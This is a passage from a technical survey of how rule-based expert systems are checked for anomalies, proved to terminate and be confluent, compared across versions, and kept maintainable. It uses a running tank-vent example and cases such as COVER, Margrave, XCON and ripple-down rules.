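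More capable checkers later ran on the NASA system. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) reports that its checker, DEVA, found 4 redundant rules, 9 unreachable predicates and many rules that could not fire. These anomalies may not all be mistakes. Lockheed had built DEVA for military projects, but by then none of them still used the kind of rules it was designed to read. The company therefore tested it mainly on its own examples and on artificial sets of about 1,000 rules.

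COVER found a clear mistake in the NASA system. One rule was supposed to detect that the backpack's automatic attitude hold had failed to correct a roll. The rule required the hold to be off and the gyro to be on, which can't both be true, so it could never fire. It should have required the hold to be on.

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on this system and four others, ranging from 105 to 550 rules. The developers had already tested and delivered all five, but COVER still found genuine errors. In DISPLAN, a planning system for the British health service, someone had introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment without fully updating the older rules. One old rule had become redundant as a result. A pair of other rules could give both "no" and "irrelevant" as answers to whether a homeless patient was going home.

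Reports of subsumed pairs, circular chains and missing rules were the least likely to indicate an error. The checks for unreachable conditions and dead ends seemed the most useful, and they took little computation. Following chains was also practical, because the chains in these systems were short. Preece and Shinghal caution that five systems are not a representative sample, and they didn't compare COVER with other methods. A later study by the company SAIC planted faults in two systems for nuclear power, and found that an enhanced version of COVER significantly helped developers and specialists locate them, compared with manual inspection.

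Preece, Talbot and Vignollet's own experiment also included testing. It used GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitors satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. People experienced in debugging such systems put a total of 77 plausible faults into three versions of it, taking care not to consider what the tools could detect. The team then applied the consistency checker SACCO, a simple completeness checker, and SYCOJET, which generates test cases and records which rules fire.

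| Kind of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute value | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faulty, missing or extra condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
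| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 55 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Together the tools found 71% of the faults, and 31 of the 55 were each found by only one tool. Preece and his co-authors therefore recommend using all three. The tools almost always missed wrong numbers, as they would miss the 80 bar in R1-tank. Testing might have found more faults with more cases, since even the largest set of cases was expected to fire only 46% of the rules.

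The consistency checker needed about 16 minutes of computer time for each version, and a person then spent 2 hours on its reports. The completeness checker ran in a second, but its reports took 4 hours to analyse because the anomalies were often far from the faults that caused them. Generating the test cases took about two days of computer time, and analysing the results took a person two days.

The results support Preece's objection only in part. SACCO could do more than Minnesota's checker, but the completeness checker was basic, and the team didn't use SACCO's most powerful checks, which take full account of what the rules can deduce. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a tool gains by following chains of rules.

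The team also had a correct version of GIBUS, which makes the checkers look easier to use than they normally are. If SACCO reported an anomaly in both the correct and the faulty version, the team dismissed it as harmless. People building a new rule set have no correct version, so they must judge every report themselves. Someone extending a working system can run the checker before and after the change and start with the new reports. But they can't dismiss all the old ones, because a new rule may have turned a harmless anomaly into a fault.

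## Proving properties of a rule set and comparing it with its previous version

A rule set can pass every check for anomalies and still misbehave when its rules fire, because checkers only look for suspicious patterns in the text of the rules. A proof covers every run on every permitted input. Researchers have mostly tried to prove termination, meaning that the rules always stop firing, and confluence, meaning that the final result does not depend on the order in which unranked rules fire. Designers may also want to prove that the system never reaches a forbidden result, such as a closed vent at 9 bar.

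Someone who has just added a rule also wants to know what it changed. A program can show this by comparing the old and new versions of the rule set on every input, even if nobody has written down a property to prove.

### Giving the rules an exact meaning

A proof must start from an exact definition of what the engine does with a rule. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, call the lack of such definitions an important gap in the study of expert systems. They quote an earlier judgment that writing them for the rule languages then in use was "a hopeless task".

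One shortcut is to read every rule as a statement of logic. Zhang and Luqi do this, but they call the result approximate because rules also change working memory. For example, before the designers added the check for an existing vent command, the tank's two original rules contradicted each other when read as logic, since at 9 bar with toxic vapour the vent would have to be both open and closed. When an engine runs those rules, the second to fire overwrites the first one's command, so the conflict doesn't arise.

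The contradiction also depends on the facts. At 9 bar with harmless vapour, the same two rules are consistent. Zhang and Luqi therefore warn against checking the rules against only the current facts. The check has to cover all the facts the system could legitimately receive.

Fadnis (2019), in *Analytics of Condition-Effect Rules*, instead defines what happens when a rule fires. A state gives every fact the value true or false. A rule is a pair (p, e), where p is its condition and e lists the facts it makes true or false. The rule can fire in a state if p holds there and e would change at least one fact. When several rules can fire, any of them may fire next. A system terminates if no sequence of firings from its initial state goes on forever. It is confluent if, for any two states it can reach, some state is reachable from both.

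Small differences between definitions can change whether a rule set counts as terminating or confluent. The original tank rules show this at 9 bar with toxic vapour, if salience is ignored so that either rule may fire first. In OPS5, refraction allows each rule to fire only once, so the rules terminate. They are not confluent, because the vent's final position depends on which rule fires last. Fadnis's model has no refraction, so R1-tank can open the vent, R2-tank can close it, and R1-tank can open it again, without end. The rules don't terminate in this model, but they are confluent, because the system can always get from either position of the vent to the other.

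Engines often fix the order in which rules fire more tightly than the official definition of their language does. Garcia de la Banda studied this gap in Constraint Handling Rules, a language for writing constraint solvers. Its theoretical definition leaves the order very open, while its engines fix much of it but not all. A proof that all runs allowed by the definition give the same result also holds for an engine, provided the definition allows every run of that engine. A program whose results can vary under the definition may still work on today's engines, but its author is then relying on an order that the language doesn't guarantee.

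### Questions that no program can settle

*Do Repeat Yourself* (2023) notes that when rules can state that something exists, no program can always tell whether applying them to a given set of facts will stop, or whether a given rule set stops on every set of facts. For example, if a rule states that every valve has a backup valve, an engine that applies it to one valve invents a second, which then needs its own backup. According to Zhang and Luqi, there is also no algorithm that can find every inconsistency in an arbitrary rule base written in first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about all or some objects.

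If the facts come from a fixed list and each is true or false, a program can decide both termination and confluence, because n facts allow only 2ⁿ states. But Fadnis proves that both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves them quickly in every case.

Fadnis's algorithm for confluence needs little memory but can take a great deal of time. It checks whether the system can get from one state to another in at most 2ⁿ firings. To do this, it tries every state as a possible halfway point and repeats the test on each half, then on each half of those, and so on. It stores only a few states at a time but may have to try an enormous number of them.

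To prove that confluence is hard to test, Fadnis turns an arbitrary computation with limited memory into rules, one for each possible step, and adds a rule that jumps from the start directly to the state in which the computation ends with "yes". The rules are confluent exactly when the computation does end with "yes", because only then do both routes lead to the same state. A fast general test for confluence would therefore give a fast way to answer any question that such a computation can answer.

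Practical tests avoid this difficulty by being one-sided. A rule set that passes has the property, but one that fails may have it too, so a person has to examine it more closely.

### Whether the rules stop firing

The best-known tests of this kind come from databases. In an active database, rules respond to changes in the data, for example by updating one table when a user changes another. In 1992, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein developed tests for termination and confluence for the rules of Starburst, an experimental IBM database system. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes Aiken and colleagues, who wrote in a later paper that rule processing "can become a nightmare" for the programmer.

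Their test for termination uses a triggering graph. Each rule is a point, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the first rule's action can trigger the second. If no path along the arrows returns to the rule where it started, the rules terminate. Rules with no incoming arrows can respond only to the original change, the next rules along the arrows can respond only to that change and to the actions of the first rules, and so on to the end of the graph.

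The test is only as good as its arrows. Aiken and colleagues compared the data that one rule changes with the data that another responds to or tests. In 1994, Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, showed how to draw fewer arrows by also taking the values into account. Two of their examples are rules for a bank:

- Bad account: if the balance is below 500 and the interest rate is above 0%, set the rate to 0%.
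- Raise rate: if the interest rate is above 1% and below 2%, set it to 2%.

Both rules test and change the interest rate, so the older method draws arrows between them in both directions and can't rule out a loop. Baralis and Widom's method treats one rule's condition as a database query and works out how the other rule's action could change its result. Raising a rate to 2% can make the bad-account rule match, so that arrow stays. But an account whose rate has just become 0% can't have a rate between 1% and 2%, so there is no arrow back. Since neither rule can trigger itself either, the pair terminates.

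In Baralis and Widom's model, a condition counts as true only when it selects data that it did not select last time, which is similar to refraction in OPS5. Their method can therefore be adapted fairly easily to expert systems. They knew of little earlier work on proving properties such as termination and confluence for expert systems, and thought these two mattered less there than in databases.

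The tank's four rules, including R3-tank, which closes the vent for inspections, have no arrows in this kind of graph. The three vent rules match only when there is no vent command yet, so when one of them adds a command, it can stop the others from firing but can't make them match. A termination test doesn't need arrows for rules that stop each other, but a diagram for predicting side effects does.

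A cycle in the graph means that the rules may run forever, but a person can sometimes still prove that they stop. The revised discount rule from the checkout example triggers itself, but it has to stop because each firing reduces the cart total towards the $100 limit. The rules that convert bar to kilopascals and back also form a cycle, but they run forever because nothing shrinks with each firing. Fadnis calls a terminating system N-bounded if no run has more than N firings. A designer who had calculated this bound for the discount rule would have noticed that 59 discounts were too many.

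In the tank example, all of this applies only to a single run on fixed readings. If the pressure hovers around 8 bar, the vent can open and close repeatedly even though every run terminates. To prove anything about a series of runs, the designers would also have to describe how the pressure responds to the vent.

### Whether the order matters

Confluence is harder to test, because two rules can interfere without triggering each other. The usual approach is to check the rules in pairs. Two rules commute if firing one and then the other always gives the same state as firing them in the opposite order. Baralis and Widom give conditions that guarantee this:

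1. Neither rule's action can make the other rule match or stop it from matching.
2. Neither rule's action can change the effect of the other's action.

A rule set without priorities is confluent if every pair of its rules commutes. To prove this, suppose two complete runs start from the same state. Commuting rules cannot start or stop one another, so both runs must fire the same rules. If two neighbouring rules in the first run fire in the opposite order in the second, swapping them leaves the result unchanged. Repeating such swaps turns the first run into the second, so both must end in the same state.

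As with termination, checking values avoids some false alarms. Another of the bank's rules adds one percentage point to the interest rates of certain customers in San Francisco whose balances are above 5,000. The bad-account rule also changes interest rates, but only for balances below 500, so the two rules never change the rate of the same account. Baralis and Widom's method takes these conditions into account and classifies the two rules as commuting.

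The test still rejects some harmless pairs. For example, suppose an account has a balance of 400 and a rate of 1.5%. If the bad-account rule fires first, the rate falls to 0% and the raise-rate rule no longer matches the account. If the raise-rate rule fires first, the rate rises to 2% and then falls to 0%. The result is the same in both orders, but the pair fails the first condition because the bad-account rule can stop the raise-rate rule from matching.

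The repaired tank rules fail for a better reason. At 9 bar with toxic vapour, and with no salience to separate them, both rules match:

- If R1-tank fires first, it opens the vent. R2-tank stops matching, and the vent stays open.
- If R2-tank fires first, it closes the vent. R1-tank stops matching, and the vent stays closed.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem if the engine happens to fire R1-tank first every time. The commutation test finds it by checking both orders, without running the rules.

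### Restoring confluence with priorities

If two rules don't commute, designers can change their conditions or rank one above the other. *Static Analysis of ECA Rules and Use of These Rules* (Kim, 1996) proposes a tool that asks for a ranking only where two rules depend on each other. With R3-tank in its original form, the tank's four rules make six pairs, and only three compete for the vent. R2-tank and R3-tank both close it, so order matters in just two pairs. Kim also points out that designers may need a unique result from only one group of rules, or may want different orders in different applications.

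Adding a priority can make a pair of rules fail the test it passed before. Suppose the pressure sensor sends a raw signal and a new rule, the converter, turns it into a reading in bar. The designers have ranked R1-tank above the converter because R1-tank is the safety rule, but haven't ranked either of them against R2-tank. The converter writes the pressure and R2-tank writes the vent command, so these two rules commute. The only unranked pair that fails is R1-tank and R2-tank, so the designers rank R1-tank above R2-tank.

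Now a signal equivalent to 9 bar arrives together with a reading of toxic vapour. The converter and R2-tank match, and either may go first:

- If the converter fires first, the new reading makes R1-tank match. R1-tank outranks R2-tank and opens the vent.
- If R2-tank fires first, it closes the vent. The converter then adds the reading, but R1-tank can't fire because there is already a vent command.

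The order of the converter and R2-tank did not matter by itself, but now it decides whether R1-tank can run before R2-tank. Aiken and colleagues' test accounts for this by also checking, for each pair of unranked rules, any rule that one of them can trigger and that outranks the other. Here that includes R1-tank, which doesn't commute with R2-tank, so the rule set fails the test. The designers can solve the problem by ranking the converter above R2-tank as well, but in a larger rule set they would need to check this new priority too.

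The designers could also have made the system confluent by ranking R2-tank above R1-tank. R2-tank would then outrank both other rules and always fire first, so they would not need to add another priority. The vent would always stay closed at 9 bar. A fixed order makes the result predictable, but the designers still have to decide which result they want.

### Ruling out a forbidden result

To prove that the vent always opens at high pressure, someone has to state this as a property and check it against everything the rules can do. A model checker does this by starting from the permitted inputs and following every rule that could fire next until there are no new states to visit. If it reaches a forbidden state, it can usually print the sequence of firings that led there.

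A constraint solver searches for a counterexample instead. The designers write the rules as constraints on unknown facts and add the opposite of what they want to prove, for example that the pressure is above 8 bar and the final vent command is not "open". With only the repaired R1-tank and R2-tank and their salience values, no set of facts satisfies all the constraints, so the property holds. If they add R3-tank with salience 40, the solver can return a counterexample, such as a pressure of 9 bar with an inspection due.

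When rules fire in chains, the constraints need a new copy of the facts for each firing. The check covers only runs up to a chosen length, so it proves the property only if no run can be longer. In the tank example, a run can include at most two firings, one of a vent rule and one of the rule that calls the inspectors, so checking runs of up to two firings covers every possible run.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program for access-control rules, which decide who may do what with which data. The rules are written in XACML, a standard language, and each one permits or denies certain requests. If several rules apply to a request, the policy determines which result wins: "permit", "deny", or that of the first applicable rule. Margrave takes this choice into account, so it can handle priority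 in a way that checkers like COVER can't.

Margrave turns the rules into a decision diagram, which tests yes-or-no facts one at a time in a fixed order and ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". Margrave stores identical branches only once and leaves out tests that make no difference. One real policy that Fisler and colleagues used has 50 such facts, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. In the worst case, a diagram grows exponentially with the number of facts, but in practice it is often much smaller.

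Their main example is a university's policy on grades, based loosely on that of Brown University. Students may receive final grades, and faculty may assign them. One property to prove is that nobody can both receive and assign final grades. Margrave found several ways to violate it as the policy developed:

1. A single request could ask to receive a grade and to assign one. The policy permitted the first action and had no rule about the second, so the request as a whole succeeded.
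2. A member of the faculty could also be a student.
3. A careless addition gave teaching assistants, who are students, the same rights as faculty.
4. A later addition allowed relatives of faculty to take courses. A professor married to another professor could then both receive and assign grades.

Checking each property took at most 10 milliseconds on a computer with a 1.5 GHz processor. Reading a policy and building its diagram took at most 355 milliseconds.

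The team dealt with the first two violations by adding assumptions to the Margrave analysis instead of changing the rules. The assumptions were that each request contains only one action and that nobody is both faculty and student. The proof then holds only if the rest of the university's software enforces them. Similarly, a proof that the tank's vent always opens at 9 bar holds only if the program feeding the engine deletes the old vent command before each run.

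Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner include an assumption of this kind in their definition. Their guarantee that a medical program will never contradict itself covers only inputs whose subjects appear in no rule's conclusion. A left-over vent command would break that condition, because the tank's rules conclude vent commands. The guarantee also covers only contradictions, so a program with this guarantee may still fail to produce a result for other reasons.

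Access-control rules are easier to analyse than most expert systems. Margrave deals with one request at a time, and no rule changes a fact that another rule tests. In a forward-chaining system, a program has to consider sequences of firings, which cause the difficulties that Fadnis describes. Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2006) come closer to this case in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, which studies policies in an environment that changes over time and identifies several questions that a program can still decide.

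### Listing what an extension changed

Many organisations have no list of properties to prove. Fisler and colleagues imagine a company that discovers sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the access rules, reloads the page and sees that the information has gone, but doesn't know what else the change affected.

Change-impact analysis, which researchers developed for access-control and firewall rules, finds every input for which two versions give different results. With decision diagrams, a program can follow both versions through the same tests at once and compare the results at the end of each path. This works whether the change was to a condition, a priority or an entire rule.

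Fisler and colleagues repeated the grades example without using any of the properties. When they compared the policy before and after the careless addition of teaching assistants, Margrave listed eight changes, all of which granted new access. Four involved final grades, which the addition was not supposed to affect. After the team corrected the rule, the listed changes involved only teaching assistants and internal grades. For the rule about relatives, all the changes concerned receiving grades, but some involved people who were also faculty. The team hoped this would lead a maintainer to think of two professors married to each other, though nothing in the list would indicate an error.

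The tank is small enough to compare by hand. The old version has the repaired R1-tank and R2-tank, with salience 30 and 20. The new version adds R3-tank, with salience 40, which closes the vent when an inspection is due. Pressure, vapour and inspection have two relevant values each, so there are eight states:

| Pressure | Vapour | Inspection due | Old vent command | New vent command | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
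| 8 bar or less | harmless | no | none | none | |
| 8 bar or less | harmless | yes | none | closed | yes |
| 8 bar or less | toxic | no | closed | closed | |
| 8 bar or less | toxic | yes | closed | closed | |
| above 8 bar | harmless | no | open | open | |
| above 8 bar | harmless | yes | open | closed | yes |
| above 8 bar | toxic | no | open | open | |
| above 8 bar | toxic | yes | open | closed | yes |

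Three states have changed. The first change is the one R3-tank was meant to make. In the other two states, the vent no longer opens at high pressure. If R3-tank also requires that the pressure is not above 8 bar, only the first change remains.

The list of differences for a large system may be too long to read, so Margrave also lets users search it and check properties of the change itself. The tank's designers could require that no extension ever removes an "open" command above 8 bar. Such a property can be useful even if the system as a whole has exceptions. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* recommend looking at examples instead of writing proofs, because "you shouldn't have to be a logician to use formal methods". The slides also advise against analysing a policy apart from the system around it.

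The comparison can find some errors that checkers miss, such as a wrong number. Suppose someone editing R1-tank accidentally changes 8 bar to 80. The program has to divide pressure at every limit that either version mentions, which gives three ranges: up to 8 bar, from 8 to 80, and above 80. Only the old version opens the vent in the middle range. If the program divided pressure only at 8 bar and tried one value on each side, it might pick 100 bar, where both versions open the vent, and find no difference.

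Errors that both versions share don't appear in the list. Even before R3-tank existed, the system called inspectors to a venting tank when an inspection fell due at 9 bar. If the author repairs R3-tank but not the rule that calls the inspectors, both versions still do this, and the comparison doesn't show it. To find the error, someone has to state the property that the system must never call inspectors to an open vent.

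The comparison also assumes that each version gives one result for each input. If the result depends on the order in which unranked rules fire, the program has to compare all possible results, or it may report a difference caused by the order rather than the edit. The comparison also covers only the facts included in it. The table leaves out old vent commands and workers near the vent, so it can't show how R3-tank affects those situations.

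### Rerunning stored cases

The more familiar way to check an extension is regression testing. Developers keep a collection of inputs with their correct results, run the new version on all of them, and investigate any result that has changed. This requires no formal definition of the rules and works even if the rules call other programs that nobody could describe in logic.

Nobody can store every case, and even a complete collection can become inadequate when an extension introduces a new fact. Suppose the tank's designers had stored all four combinations of pressure and vapour before anyone thought of inspections. These cases would test the old rules completely, because those rules depend on nothing else. All four would still pass after someone added R3-tank, because none of them has an inspection due. The two dangerous changes occur only when an inspection is due and the pressure is high.

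Tests can find faults that an analysis of the rules can't, because they run the actual engine. Drools 10.2.0, for example, fixed a fault in activation groups. Anyone who based a proof on the manual would have concluded that only one rule in a group could fire, but a test in which two rules in the group matched could have exposed the fault.

Martin and Xie (2007), in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, combine the two approaches. They observe that writing tests for access-control rules is tedious and often leaves some of the rules' behaviours untested, so they use change-impact analysis to generate the tests. An input on which two versions differ is a good test because it is certain to exercise the change. For the tank, the comparison would add three cases to the four already stored. A person still has to decide the correct result for each one,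 and for the two at high pressure the old result is correct.

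## Keeping a large rule base changeable

Checkers, proofs and comparisons help people examine a change after it is written, but they don't make the next change easier to write. In a large rule base, writing changes can take more work than examining them. The best-known case is XCON, which began as R1 and configured DEC's computers. McDermott concluded from building it that refining and extending a system's knowledge is "quite easy" when the knowledge consists of rules. Seven years later XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it was becoming harder and harder to change.

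### How XCON became hard to change

Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year means 3,100 changes, or about a dozen every working day. The rule set had grown eightfold since June 1980, so the number of pairs in which one rule might affect another had grown about 64-fold, to 38 million. Most of those pairs would never interact, but a maintainer had no quick way to tell which would.

McDermott's optimism came from the early months, when he could still know the whole system. He had extracted 480 rules from DEC's experts. Of these, 96 described situations in which R1 should start a subtask, and the other 384 described how it could extend a partial configuration. A separate database held facts about the 420 components, such as voltage or number of ports, so the rules didn't have to list them.

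Rules that started a subtask had the same form as rules that carried one out, so a reader had to tell them apart by their conditions. This matters more as a system grows and passes to people who didn't write it. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) say that one of the major difficulties in maintaining large expert systems is that nobody has properly specified what each rule is for. They describe XCON's maintenance as a "nightmare".

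R1 also relied on an implicit form of priority. Several rules matched on almost every cycle. The order in which they fired often made no difference, but when it did, R1 depended heavily on what McDermott calls the special case strategy. Under this strategy, a match goes first if it uses all the facts of another match and at least one more. This is convenient for a builder who answers each objection from an expert with a narrower rule. But, as with other forms of specificity, a maintainer who adds a condition only to restrict a rule may also move it ahead of others.

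Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a program like R1 for telephone equipment at AT&T, write in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that R1's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid. DEC estimated that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year, and some of AT&T's products were changing almost as fast. The pace of change came from the products, so DEC would have faced it in any language. How the knowledge is written down can only affect how much work each change takes.

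### RIME

In response, DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and wrote a successor system, XCON-in-RIME. In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) presented the language as preliminary work towards a tool for acquiring knowledge. DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. According to Wright and colleagues, the project found ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of that knowledge.

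Soloway and his co-authors set out to evaluate whether XCON-in-RIME could be easier to maintain than XCON. DEC was still writing the new system, so it had no maintenance record to measure. Bachant was also close to the project, as her chapter on the language shows.

Assessors can still establish a good deal on paper. They can take a change that XCON has already been through and work out how many rules would have to change in each version. They can also check whether a newcomer could tell what a rule is for by reading it. Even if the assessors want the new system to succeed, other people can inspect and dispute their arguments.

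But an assessment on paper can't show what happens after several years of deadlines, when maintainers may have put rules in the wrong module because it was quicker. XCON is an example. McDermott's verdict that it was easy to extend was also an early judgment by someone close to the project, and his experience up to then supported it. A convincing test of RIME would have compared the hours and faults per change in both systems over the same years and, ideally, for the same new products. Wright and colleagues' short history of R1 mentions that DEC had to develop special techniques to make maintenance easier and cheaper, but it gives no figure for the saving.

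### Describing the product instead of the steps

AT&T's team instead wrote the product knowledge for its own program, PROSE, in C-Classic, a language for describing classes of things and the limits on them. For example, one type of equipment shelf has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, so the description limits the number of one kind to seven minus the number of the other. If a customer asks for six of one and two of the other, the system detects a contradiction.

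C-Classic has if-then rules but no conflict resolution. When the system determines that an item fits a description, every rule attached to that description fires and adds information about the item. If two rules add incompatible information, the system reports an error, often while a developer is still compiling the knowledge base.

This removes many of the accidents that priority causes, because a new rule can't override an old one unnoticed. It also makes exceptions harder to write. R1-tank and R2-tank would produce an error whenever both applied, and the designers would have to narrow one of them. The language suits a product catalogue, where a contradiction usually means that an order is invalid. But a controller has to do something about the vent even when two of its goals conflict.

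Wright and colleagues report that consistency checking had "a very beneficial effect" on the maintainability of PROSE. They were describing their own system, and their report is based on experience rather than a count of faults or hours. They also had the advantage of starting from scratch. DEC had thousands of existing rules, and a company in that position may prefer a method that leaves its rules unchanged.

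### Groups of rules with declared interfaces

Jacob and Froscher proposed keeping ordinary if-then rules and dividing them into groups automatically. Most facts pass between rules of the same group. For the few that cross between groups, the programmers can declare what the fact means and what the other groups may assume about it. A maintainer who changes a group then has to understand that group and respect its declarations, but doesn't have to read the other groups.

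In the tank example, one group of rules might prepare the sensor readings, a second might set the vent command, and a third might handle inspections. The second group uses the pressure reading from the first, so the declaration for pressure could be "one reading in bar, present throughout the run". The rule that replaced bar with kilopascals would break this declaration, and the rule's author could see that without knowing that R1-tank exists.

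The inspection rule, R3-tank, would not break any declaration. It belongs to the vent group and writes a legitimate vent command, so its conflict with R1-tank is inside the group. Grouping doesn't detect this conflict, but it still helps because the author has to read only the vent rules to find it.

Declared facts omit any dependency that exists only in the priority numbers, such as the one between R3-tank and the original rule for calling the inspectors. The diagram that Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed for the Hubble system omits them too. Rules with such dependencies are therefore worth rewriting before dividing a rule set into groups.

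### Explicit dispatch

Yen and colleagues borrowed polymorphism from object-oriented programming, where different kinds of object respond to the same request in their own ways. In their system, CLASP, a rule's action is always a request for a named operation. The different ways of carrying out that operation, called methods, are written separately, each with its own conditions. Choosing which methods to run is called dispatch.

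In one of their examples, a rule for a car calls the operation "display status" whenever the driver's door is open. One method displays a warning if the tyre pressure is low, and another does so if the brake fluid is low. Someone can add a battery warning as a third method without changing the rule. Because the rule names the operation, a reader can see what the rule is for.

Each operation has a declared sequence of filters that decides which of the applicable methods run. Yen and colleagues give five examples:

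- "Preferences" removes any method that someone has declared less preferable than another candidate.
- "Most specific" removes any method whose conditions another candidate narrows.
- "Last one" keeps only the method that someone defined most recently.
- "Select one" picks a method at random.
- "Select all" keeps everything that is left.

The car's status display uses "most specific" and then "select all", so that the driver sees every warning. If an operation's author doesn't specify a sequence, CLASP applies the first three filters in the order listed.

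CLASP measures specificity more strictly than CLIPS, which counts tests. In CLASP, one method is more specific than another if both belong to the same operation and the second applies whenever the first does. Adding conditions about the vapour sensor to R2-tank could move it ahead of R1-tank under CLIPS's count, but not in CLASP, because R2-tank can still apply when the pressure is low.

To compare two methods, CLASP looks for a way to match up their variables so that the conditions of one imply those of the other. It also uses the definitions of the terms. Suppose one method requires a person with a child who is a graduate, and another requires a "successful father" with a daughter. By definition, all of a successful father's children are graduates, so CLASP can infer that the second method is narrower, although its conditions don't specify the daughter's education. The number of possible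 matches grows exponentially with the number of variables, so CLASP uses several techniques to shorten the search.

The tank shows what this changes. Let "set vent" be an operation that some rule requests once for each new set of readings, and let the designers define these methods in this order:

1. R1-tank: if the pressure is above 8 bar, open the vent.
2. R2-tank: if the vapour is toxic, close the vent.
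3. R4-tank: if the pressure is above 8 bar and the vapour is toxic, use the scrubber.

At 9 bar with toxic vapour, all three rules apply. R4-tank is narrower than the other two, so the "most specific" filter removes them and the gas goes through the scrubber. When R4-tank was an ordinary rule with salience 10, R1-tank shadowed it, but here its author didn't have to choose a salience value.

Someone then adds R3-tank, which closes the vent if an inspection is due, and an inspection falls due while the pressure is 9 bar and the vapour is harmless. R1-tank and R3-tank both apply, and neither is narrower than the other, so the third filter, "last one", selects R3-tank because it is the newest. The vent stays closed, just as it did when R3-tank had salience 40.

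The designers can prevent this by declaring that R1-tank is preferable to R3-tank. The advantage over salience is that all the methods for the vent belong to one operation and the preference is written in words next to them. However, "last one" is still an implicit convention, and it favours the most recently added method. None of the five filters reports a tie between two methods, so a team that wanted to catch such conflicts would need to add one that does, at least during testing.

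Yen and colleagues support their case with a simple example, not with records of people maintaining a large system. Their approach, like RIME, PROSE and Jacob and Froscher's groups, rests on the assumption that maintainers can keep a well-organised description of the whole field of knowledge.

### Ripple-down rules

Some people who maintained medical expert systems came to doubt that assumption. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites a report by Paul Compton on a system that always needed one more essential change. A rule base may keep changing even if the field is stable, because experience keeps revealing cases nobody had thought of.

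Compton had worked on Garvan ES1, a program in Sydney that added comments to patients' biochemistry reports to help their general practitioners. It was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its maintainers were still changing it in 1989. In *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, Richards (2009) traces ripple-down rules to the maintainers' frustration with this work. Compton and his colleague Jansen had concluded that experts justify a conclusion for the case in front of them, and never explain how they reached it. A pathologist who says "because the hormone level is high" is distinguishing this patient from some other patient, and may not mean it as a general law.

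The method therefore collects rules only as corrections, and keeps each one with the case that prompted it:

1. The system gives its conclusion for a real case, and an expert looks at it.
2. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert states the right one.
3. The system finds the rule that gave the wrong conclusion and retrieves its cornerstone case, the case for which somebody wrote that rule.
4. The expert picks one or more features that distinguish the new case from the cornerstone case. These become the conditions of a new rule.
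5. The system attaches the new rule at the point where its search ended, and stores the new case as the new rule's own cornerstone.

In the pure form of the method, an expert who thinks a rule is wrong adds an exception to it, and nobody edits or deletes existing rules.

The rules form a tree. Each rule has up to two branches, one leading to the rule the engine tries next if the conditions hold and the other to the rule it tries if they don't. The search starts from a default rule that always holds, and the engine takes its conclusion from the last rule it tried whose conditions held. A rule's place in the tree determines when the engine tries it and which conclusion it replaces, so there is no conflict set or salience.

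### Three corrections to the tank

Suppose the designers rebuild the tank's rules this way. They start with Rule 0, which always holds and gives no vent command. An engineer then corrects the system on three cases:

| Case | Pressure | Vapour | Inspection due | System's answer | Correct answer | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 bar | harmless | no | none | open | Rule 1: if the pressure is above 8 bar, open |
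| 2 | 7 bar | harmless | yes | none | closed | Rule 2: if an inspection is due, close |
| 3 | 9 bar | toxic | no | open | scrubber | Rule 3: if the vapour is toxic, use the scrubber |

In case 1, only Rule 0 exists, so Rule 1 becomes an exception to it. In case 2, Rule 0 holds and Rule 1 fails. The search ends there, and the system attaches Rule 2 so that the engine tries it only if Rule 1 fails.

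Rule 1 applies to case 3 but gives the wrong answer. The system retrieves Rule 1's cornerstone, case 1, and compares it with case 3. The two cases differ only in the vapour, so the vapour becomes the condition of Rule 3, which is added as an exception to Rule 1. In full, Rule 3 means "if the pressure is above 8 bar and the vapour is toxic, use the scrubber", although the engineer wrote only the part about vapour.

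Now an inspection falls due at 9 bar with harmless vapour. Rules 0 and 1 hold, then Rule 3 fails. The last rule that held is Rule 1, so the vent opens. The engine doesn't try Rule 2, because it reaches that rule only at 8 bar or less. R3-tank, which has the same condition as Rule 2, kept the vent shut in this situation.

The tree also limits which stored cases a new rule can affect. A new rule can affect only cases whose search ends where the system attached it, and all of those got their answer from the rule that erred. The erring rule answers only one stored case, its own cornerstone, because every other stored case gets its answer from its own rule. As long as the new rule's conditions exclude that cornerstone, no stored answer can change. One comparison is therefore enough, however large the tree is, whereas regression testing would mean rerunning every stored case.

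This guarantee covers only the stored cases. If case 2 had arrived before case 1, the engineer would have attached the inspection rule directly to Rule 0. No inspection is due in case 1, so the inspection rule would have failed, and the system would have attached the pressure rule after it. If an inspection then fell due at 9 bar, the engine would try the inspection rule first, find that it held, and keep the vent closed without trying the pressure rule.

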